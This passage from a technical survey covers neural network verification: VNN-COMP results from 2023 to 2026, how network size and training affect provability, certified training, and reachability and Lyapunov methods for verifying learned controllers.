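| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | α,β-CROWN, 930.9 of 1,000 | Higher penalty of 150 points, no more bonus for speed |
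| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN, 1,200 of 1,200 | Two tracks, chosen by vote |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 of 1,600 | Two sets of results, with different checks on counterexamples |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 of 2,400 | VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter checks on counterexamples |

The 2024 score comes from the original results, in which the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, for giving correct verdicts in the wrong output format. The organisers later published corrected results.

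Over these years, the other families of verifier fell in the rankings or stopped competing. Marabou, running on ordinary processors, came second in 2023 with 594.1 points. It competed again in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026. The star-set tool nnenum fell from fifth in 2023 to eleventh in 2026.

FastBATLLNN, a 2023 entrant, could verify only one type of network, the two-level lattice. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. It solved 32 instances in the one benchmark made for it and finished last, with 100 points. In 2026, five general tools solved all 32 instances of that benchmark.

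Brix and colleagues observed in 2023 that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and the later reports support this. Some differences remain, since NeuralSAT also learns clauses, and PyRAT and CORA compute their bounds with zonotopes, but all the leading tools now combine fast bounds with splitting on graphics processors.

α,β-CROWN's lead over second place has also shrunk, from 34% of the maximum score in 2023 to 9% in 2025 and 3% in 2026.

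### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 3,373 instances, and a tool that reached the time limit on every one would have run for 132 hours.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
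| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
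| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. In the extended track it solved all 245 and scored 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

The ranking rewards tools that can handle many kinds of network. Bright solved more instances than NNV but ranked two places lower, because it supports only simple architectures and entered 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered 19.

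Mistakes also affected the rankings. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in one benchmark but gave 86 wrong verdicts, which reduced its score for that benchmark to 0. If it had answered "unknown" every time it gave a wrong verdict, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT. Agate, which one person developed, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

### Vibecheck

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI model what they want and letting it write the code. Bak described the project in "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding", published in July 2026.

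Vibecheck combines methods from every family of verifier except clause learning. It uses bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Most of these methods had been public for years, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an AI agent can now turn published research into a working verifier than of new ideas in verification. Vibecheck solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, which Wehbe and Bak also entered and which Bak's group has developed since 2020.

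Vibecheck gave no wrong verdicts in either track. This is good evidence that its counterexamples are correct, because the organisers checked them, but weaker evidence that its proofs are, because a false proof could have gone unnoticed. In the longer term, the organisers want to require certificates for UNSAT verdicts.

### Wrong verdicts and the checking of counterexamples

In 2025 some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one with an exact check and one with a small tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues give the tolerance as 10⁻⁶. The looser check accepted more counterexamples, and these contradicted more proofs. SobolBox's wrong verdicts rose from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20,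 although the ranking changed only in fifth and sixth place. But a tolerance can also make a property that is true by a tiny margin count as false. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample also refutes any rival's proof. If it misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its 10 points but the rivals keep theirs. In the two-neuron example, the property f(x) ≤ 0.50005 is true, yet a tool that returned x = 0.5 would get the same 10 points as one that proved it. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance was credited both ways.

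### How much a simple tool can solve

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how many instances need an advanced verifier. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, without ever splitting the problem. It returns "unknown" if the bounds are still too loose.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track, on a machine without a graphics card. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The advanced methods therefore matter mainly for proofs, since an ordinary attack finds most of the counterexamples. A tool's total doesn't separate proofs from counterexamples, which make up more than a third of α,β-CROWN's total.

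The 46% also depends heavily on which instances the proposers chose. More than half of SuperSimple's verdicts came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, and it solved 32% of the instances in all the other benchmarks combined. But it proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks because their proposers had removed the images that CROWN alone could verify, and a simple tool would have done better on the full set of test images.

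Kaulen suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved if SuperSimple can handle nearly all of it. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a benchmark of malware classifiers. Several other benchmarks are too hard for SuperSimple but no longer show which of the stronger tools is better. In one, nine tools solved all 60 instances.

### Points without a proof

Some of the proofs in the table are not strict proofs. SobolBox samples the network at many points, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and returns "unsat" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The competition gives them the same 10 points as a proof, and in 2026 only two of SobolBox's verdicts turned out to be wrong. NNV and n2v are sound on most problems but also have a statistical method that offers only a probabilistic guarantee.

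It can be hard to judge whether an "unsat" verdict is correct. On a benchmark of small vision Transformers, ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had excluded every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's verdicts may still be correct. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on the same benchmark, because Gurobi could report that a problem had no solution when counterexamples were expected. Leaving out ACT's result would raise the scores of both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck by more than 30 points without changing their order.

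### Tuning and home advantage

Most teams adjust their tools to each benchmark. NNV used the same procedure for every problem in 2023 but now uses different ones for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool, unlike many others, needs no tuning. An engineer with a new network would have to find good settings without months of preparation, so the tuned tools' results probably overstate what that engineer could achieve. The organisers have listed reducing tuning as an aim in every report since 2023.

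Entrants also design many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them with outside collaborators, and other entrants proposed at least six more. Both general chairs entered tools. Bak entered Vibecheck and nnenum, and Taylor Johnson entered NNV and n2v. Three of the four people in charge of the evaluation worked on CORA or SuperSimple.

The scores show little sign that proposing benchmarks helped the winner against its closest rival. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks from other sources. It lost points only on the seven that its own team had proposed, where Vibecheck scored slightly higher, 646 points to 644. A subtler bias is possible, because people tend to propose problems that existing tools can at least attempt. The organisers publish the results and the scoring scripts, so anyone can repeat these calculations.

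### Measuring progress over time

Scores from different years are not comparable, because the benchmarks changed and each score depends on the best rival's result. PyRAT's drop from 83% of the maximum in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 76% in 2026 therefore does not show that it got worse. Counts of solved instances are not comparable either. α,β-CROWN solved 2,285 instances in 2024, 2,575 in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the regular track grew from 12 to 24 benchmarks over that time.

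A fixed set of hard problems would show whether verifiers are improving. All four reports from 2023 to 2026 suggest adding scored benchmarks for this purpose, but the competition still has none. The aircraft benchmark comes closest, with the same 186 problems and 116-second limit in all four years. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, so it can no longer show improvement in the number of problems solved.

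## How large the proved networks are, and what makes a network provable

In 2017 Reluplex proved properties of networks with about 13,000 parameters. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark that used a single network with 138 million parameters. Yet the same verifier could not decide 28 of 180 problems on image classifiers with at most 1.1 million parameters. Whether a verifier can prove a property depends less on the network's size than on how many inputs may vary, how far they may vary, and how the developers trained the network.

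### The record from 2017 to 2026

The rows for 2025 and 2026 give α,β-CROWN's results, taken from the per-benchmark counts in Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. A problem counts as unsolved if the tool in that row reached no verdict within the time limit, even if another tool did. Where the limit varies within a benchmark, the table shows the average.

| Year | Network | Size | Inputs that vary | Property | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
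|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu (Reluplex) | 13,000 parameters, 300 ReLUs | 5 | Rules for advisories | At least 50 hours | 130 | 36 | 5 |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 residual (MIPVerify) | 107,496 ReLUs | 3,072 | Robustness at 8/255 | 20 minutes | 2,240 | 7,729 | 31 |
| 2025 | CIFAR-100 residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | Robustness | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| 2026 | CIFAR-100 residual | Same | 3,072 | Robustness | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
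| 2025 | Tiny ImageNet residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Robustness | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| 2026 | Tiny ImageNet residual | Same | 9,408 | Robustness | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| 2025 | VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Robustness | 20 minutes | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | VGG-16 | Same | 1 to 150,528 | Robustness | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for advisories | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
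| 2026 | Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a threshold | 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 2026 | Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Image matches the requested distance | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 2026 | Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Robustness to tiny camera movements | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| 2026 | Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | Robustness | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |

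The MIPVerify row comes from the version of the paper published in 2019. Most of the 7,729 counterexamples are photographs that the network misclassified even when unaltered.

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design for image classification. They are a good test of progress, because the proposers removed the images that CROWN alone could verify. The test images change from year to year, but α,β-CROWN's rise from 100 proofs to 127 on CIFAR-100 is probably too large to be luck. On Tiny ImageNet it hardly improved. (Ladner and colleagues list 9,408 inputs for that network but also describe its images as 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, which would make 12,288. The smaller number is exactly 56 × 56 × 3, so the network probably takes cropped images.)

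The safer figure for proofs on the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 is α,β-CROWN's 100. NNV received credit for 190, but 19 of those were wrong under the looser of that year's two checks on counterexamples, and others may rest on NNV's statistical method.

### The aircraft networks then and now

In Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex took from seconds to days per ACAS Xu problem. VNN-COMP allows 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved every problem within that limit in 2026. The following table compares Reluplex's times with those of PyRAT, one of the three. PyRAT's 2026 times exclude the few seconds it needs to start.

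| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours per proof on average, with 4 of 45 networks undecided | under 3 seconds on each of the 45 networks |
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | no verdict | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | 28 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

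Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false. PyRAT found an encounter in which the network advises a strong turn even though the two aircraft are far apart in altitude.

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware. Reluplex ran on ordinary processors, while PyRAT had 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics card. The star-set tool nnenum is a fairer comparison because it used no graphics card in 2026. It proved property 6 in 36 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors, so it used at most about 39 minutes of processor time, compared with Reluplex's 50 hours. Newer processors can explain only a small part of that difference, so most of it must come from better methods.

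SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and computes bounds without splitting, decided 92 of these 186 problems, so about half of them no longer need a search.

### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG-16, which classifies photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories, is by far the largest network in the table, but its parameter count is a poor measure of the verifier's work. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so it can have few parameters and many neurons. VGG-16's first layer has 1,792 parameters and 3.2 million ReLUs, while its first fully connected layer has 103 million parameters and only 4,096 ReLUs.

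The 18 properties also differ greatly in difficulty. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The first layer has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The rest have constant values and are therefore stable. The affected area grows in later layers, but the verifier still only has to search over one pixel's values.

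When every input can vary, a problem's difficulty depends on how much each one can vary, and the benchmark's proposer does not state that range. In 2025 nnenum solved 15 of the 18 problems without a graphics card, even though the star sets it uses work best when few inputs vary. Most of these problems are therefore probably much easier than the network's size suggests.

The largest image generators have 68 million parameters and five varying inputs. One input sets how far in front of the camera a vehicle should appear, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network uses the generated image to estimate the vehicle's distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The image has up to 4,096 pixels, but they all depend on the same five inputs.

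Lattice networks are an even clearer case. Such a network takes the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions and outputs the largest of these minima. The largest one in the benchmark combines just 64 linear functions of two inputs. General verifiers need an ordinary fully connected network, so the proposer rewrote it as one with 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

One benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, uses a network with 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all six problems by finding counterexamples, which a tool can do without proving anything about the input region. These results are therefore little evidence that it can prove properties of networks with that many inputs.

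### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of unstable neurons is a much better guide than size to how hard a network is to verify. When MIPVerify checked two digit classifiers with the same design, it took far longer on the one with more unstable neurons.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University use this effect to create harder test problems. Their program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays exactly the same. For example, suppose that a neuron is always on because z lies between 0.6 and 1. Then

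z = 0.8 + ReLU(z − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − z),

so two unstable neurons can replace the stable one. At z = 0.8 both of them output 0. But the triangle relaxation allows the first to output 0.1, so the verifier must consider a total of 0.9 instead of 0.8. Repeating this across a layer adds many such errors.

In 2025 the ReluSplitter benchmark had 220 problems, and α,β-CROWN left 49 unsolved. The 2026 version had 120 problems, some with their original networks and some with rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120, while SuperSimple solved only 52. The problems with rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit, so these results don't show how much the rewriting slowed the tools.

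A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and loosens the relaxation of each unstable one. In the two-neuron example, a radius of 0.05 around x = 0.4 leaves both neurons stable. At 0.2, neuron 2 is unstable, and at 0.5 both are.

When the radius is small enough, a verifier can decide properties of large networks even if every pixel can change. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 problems for the indoor object classifiers, which have up to 7.4 million parameters. The properties cover camera movements of around 10 micrometres, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera moves much further than that between pictures.

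**Number of inputs.** If each input can change by up to ε, a first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ can move up or down by as much as

ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.02 and ε is 8/255. With five varying inputs, z can move by about 0.003. With 3,072, it can move by about 1.9, which is enough to make many neurons unstable. With few inputs, the verifier can also split the input region directly, as it does for ACAS Xu.

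A benchmark of sentence classifiers falls between these extremes. Each network has 128 ReLUs and takes each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. α,β-CROWN solved all of the benchmark's 1,080 problems, with a limit of 20 seconds each.

**Depth.** Errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer. Doubling the output of the two-neuron example gives

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which maps every input between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1. Its output can therefore serve as the input of another copy. However many copies follow one another, the true maximum stays at 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 after one copy, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. Linear bounds lose less at each layer, but their errors can build up in the same way.

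**Activation function.** Some traffic sign classifiers in the competition replace ReLU with the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. When a neuron's input can be positive or negative, its output can jump between the two, which makes good linear bounds difficult. No tool proved any of the 45 properties in 2025 or 2026, mainly because the networks are not robust. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the properties in 2025 and 36 in 2026. The proposers tested demanding radii of up to 15, on pixel values from 0 to 255.

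### Training a network so that a verifier can handle it

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. On the interval from −1 to 1, this network has exactly the same output as the two-neuron example:

ReLU(½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x))

Interval arithmetic proves f(x) ≤ 0.6 for this network without any splits, although the network should be harder by most of the measures above. It has three neurons instead of two, an extra layer, and all three neurons are unstable. But the outputs of the two inner ReLUs are never negative, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5. For the original network it gives 1, which is too loose to prove the property.

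Certified training looks for weights like these by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. The best-known version uses interval arithmetic, and Sven Gowal and others showed in 2018 that it works well despite its loose bounds. For each training image, it computes a range for every class score at the chosen radius. It then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others:

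| Class | Score for the original image | Range over the region | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Wrong, first | 1 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, second | 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is 0.17 for the original scores. The interval-bound loss is the same loss computed from the worst-case scores, and it is 1.10 because a wrong class is ahead. If training lowers the interval-bound loss until the correct class has the highest worst-case score, interval arithmetic alone proves that the image is robust.

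At the start of training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful, so developers usually begin with a radius of 0 and raise it gradually.

Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and others proposed a different objective in 2018, which rewards stable neurons directly. For each neuron with bounds l and u, it adds the term

−tanh(1 + l·u).

A stable neuron has l and u on the same side of 0, so their product is positive and the term is close to −1. A very unstable neuron has a large negative product and a term close to 1. In the two-neuron example on the full interval, neuron 1 contributes 0 and neuron 2 contributes −0.24. On the region from 0.6 to 1, where both are stable, they contribute −0.92 and −0.78. Training minimises the sum of these terms along with the ordinary loss, which pushes neurons away from their switching points. Xiao and colleagues reported that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster,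 beyond the speedup from removing small weights.

Interval-bound training must keep the weights small to keep the intervals narrow, and small weights limit what the network can learn. Adversarial training reduces accuracy less, but an attack may miss the worst input, so the adversarial loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss.

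MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and others introduced in 2024, mixes the two:

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval-bound loss

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. If the adversarial loss is 0.4, the interval-bound loss is 1.10 and α is 0.1, the result is 0.47. A small α preserves more of the network's accuracy but leaves the bounds looser, so the verifier relies more on branch and bound.

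Certified training also helps explain the results on the residual networks with millions of parameters. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, so α,β-CROWN's results on them do not show how it would perform on ordinarily trained classifiers of the same size.

### What provability costs

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional design, and the wide version has larger layers. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value α,β-CROWN could reach with unlimited time.

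| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
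| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Good classifiers with ordinary training label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. On unaltered photographs, the CNN-7 network for radius 2/255 gets about one in six wrong, and the one for 8/255 gets more than two in five wrong. A change of 8/255 in each colour value is barely visible to a person. Few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee that covers only small changes to individual pictures.

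Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved since MIPVerify's experiments, though. From the best MIPVerify results described earlier to those here, it rose from 49.80% to 66.04% at radius 2/255 and from 22.40% to 35.49% at 8/255. Much of this progress comes from better training. MIPVerify had already decided more than 99% of the images for both older networks, so a faster verifier could hardly have raised their figures.

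The timeouts now make it hard to compare training methods. At radius 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, but verification timed out on more than twice as many images for the wide network. Its true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the ordinary network's from 66.04% to 72.62%, so either could be more robust. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well.

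Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training, because a better network is of limited use if nobody can prove its guarantees in a reasonable time. The 2,994 timeouts in this experiment used about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict. α,β-CROWN decided about 95% of all the images and nearly 99% of those at radius 8/255. The problem is worst at radius 2/255, where the networks are the most accurate. Developers who want more accuracy may choose a smaller α, which would probably increase the number of timeouts.

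Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 problems, ten from each network. For each network he chose two problems that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer, and three that had timed out. In 2026, with an average time limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, found counterexamples to 11 and left 22 unsolved. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. At least one of the 22 unsolved properties is false, because Vibecheck found a counterexample to it in 4.2 seconds.

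## Proving how a learned controller behaves over time

The proofs described so far concern a single run of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly. After an aircraft network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and moments later the network receives a new input that depends partly on that advisory. This is called a closed loop. The plant is the physical system that the network controls, and its dynamics are the equations for how it moves.

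Proving that each advisory is correct does not prove that two aircraft never collide. A network can satisfy the rule "turn right when a nearby intruder approaches from the left" and still advise the turn too late, or reverse it a few seconds later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

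Two years later, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that the system was unsafe in closed loop. Reluplex had earlier proved most of the properties it tested on the same prototype. Bak and Tran divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They made assumptions that favoured the networks, namely perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly and manoeuvre ideally, and an intruder that only flies straight.

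The two-neuron network can also serve as a controller. Let x be the distance from a target, and let each step move the system towards it by half the network's output:

next x = x − ½·f(x)

The property f(x) ≤ 0.6 is true, but it doesn't show whether the system reaches the target. The system halves its distance to the target at every step if it starts at x = 0.4, but it never moves if it starts at x = 1, because f(1) = 0.

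### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. If no set up to time T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe until T.

The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. They compute each enclosure from the previous one, so the errors build up. The table shows this for the example, with x starting between 0.2 and 0.4.

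| Step | True range of x | Range computed with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.025 to 0.05 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

The true range shrinks, but the computed one grows because the boxes treat x and f(x) as independent. The lower end of the first computed range combines x = 0.2 with an output of 0.4, which occurs only at x = 0.4. A better network verifier would not help, because the boxes already use the exact range of f at each step. Linear bounds avoid this error by keeping the output as a function of x. Here f(x) = x, so the next state is exactly ½x.

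Boxes also fit badly around a set that rotates, which causes wrapping error. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If each turn is applied to the previous box and the result is boxed again, then after eight turns the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times the area.

### What the tools solved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. All four extend methods from single-network verification. For example, CROWN-Reach uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the controller, and encloses the plant's motion with polynomials that have guaranteed error terms. CORA uses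 a generalised form of zonotope for both the controller and the plant.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Proved |
| Cart on a spring | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| Single pendulum | Stay within an angle range from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
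| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach a set height and hold it, within 5 s | Proved |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Double pendulum | Stay within limits for 0.4 or 1 s | Proved for one controller, false for the other |
| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | False |
| VerticalCAS | Stay 100 feet above or below an intruder for 10 s | Some cases proved, others false |
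| Cart and pole | Hold the pole upright from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of initial states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The time spans are also short, but the proofs can still take a lot of computation. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, but CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the initial states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking each initial range to a hundredth of its width.

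The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so analysing ten seconds of motion means passing through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded with the initial ranges reduced to 40% of their original widths. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

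How a controller is trained affects how easily it can be verified, as with image classifiers. The navigation benchmark includes one controller trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and one trained on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

The same 12 benchmarks appeared in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts in both years. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

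### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Most of these tools analyse one step at a time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead links copies of the controller and plant for all time steps into a single graph, much like a very deep network. Linear bounds can then capture how a late state depends on the initial one.

Plants often contain functions of several variables, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. Bound propagation normally relaxes the cosine and the product separately. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, computes bounds on the whole function over a grid and places one flat surface below the function and another above it. On the unicycle benchmark, relaxing the parts separately gave a set about a third the size of CLIPPER's but took seven times as long.

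When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron, as single-network verifiers do. It can also split the state at an intermediate time, for example by whether the speed after ten steps is below or above 1. With 96 parts in total, splitting both initial and intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, after converting the plants to discrete time steps. Eight of the specifications appeared to be true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It also computed reachable sets for the four false ones. CORA produced results for eight of the 12 problems. Two older tools based on mixed-integer programming solved four each, and CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster on those. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states rotates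 and CLIPPER's boxes fit it badly. No tool in this comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A reachability proof normally covers a controller's behavior only up to a fixed time. Certificate methods avoid this limit by finding a function of the state whose value must keep changing in the right direction as the system runs.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like a measure of remaining energy. Suppose that, for every state x in a region, the next state is also in the region and satisfies

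V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. Then V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, and the system approaches the target however long it runs.

For the two-neuron controller, we can use V(x) = x, the region from 0 to 0.9, and κ = 0.05. The condition becomes x − ½·f(x) ≤ 0.95x, which simplifies to f(x) ≥ 0.1x. This holds throughout the region, including at the tightest point, x = 0.9, where f(x) is 0.1 and the requirement is 0.09. The next state also stays in the region, because f(x) is never negative there and never exceeds x. So two inequalities about a single step prove that the distance falls by at least 5% at every future step. If the region included x = 1, where the system is stuck, the condition would fail.

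For more complicated plants, developers usually train a second network to serve as V. They then give the verifier one large function containing the controller, the plant and both copies of V. The proof doesn't rely on the training being correct, because the verifier checks the result. If it finds a state where the condition fails, the developers can add that state to the training data and try again.

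A practical difficulty is that verifiers normally take a box as their input region, while the natural region for a Lyapunov function is the set of states where V is below some level ρ. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to state the condition over a surrounding box. For every x in the box, at least one of these must hold:

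- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region of interest.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

If α,β-CROWN proves this, a system that starts in the box with V below ρ can never leave that region.

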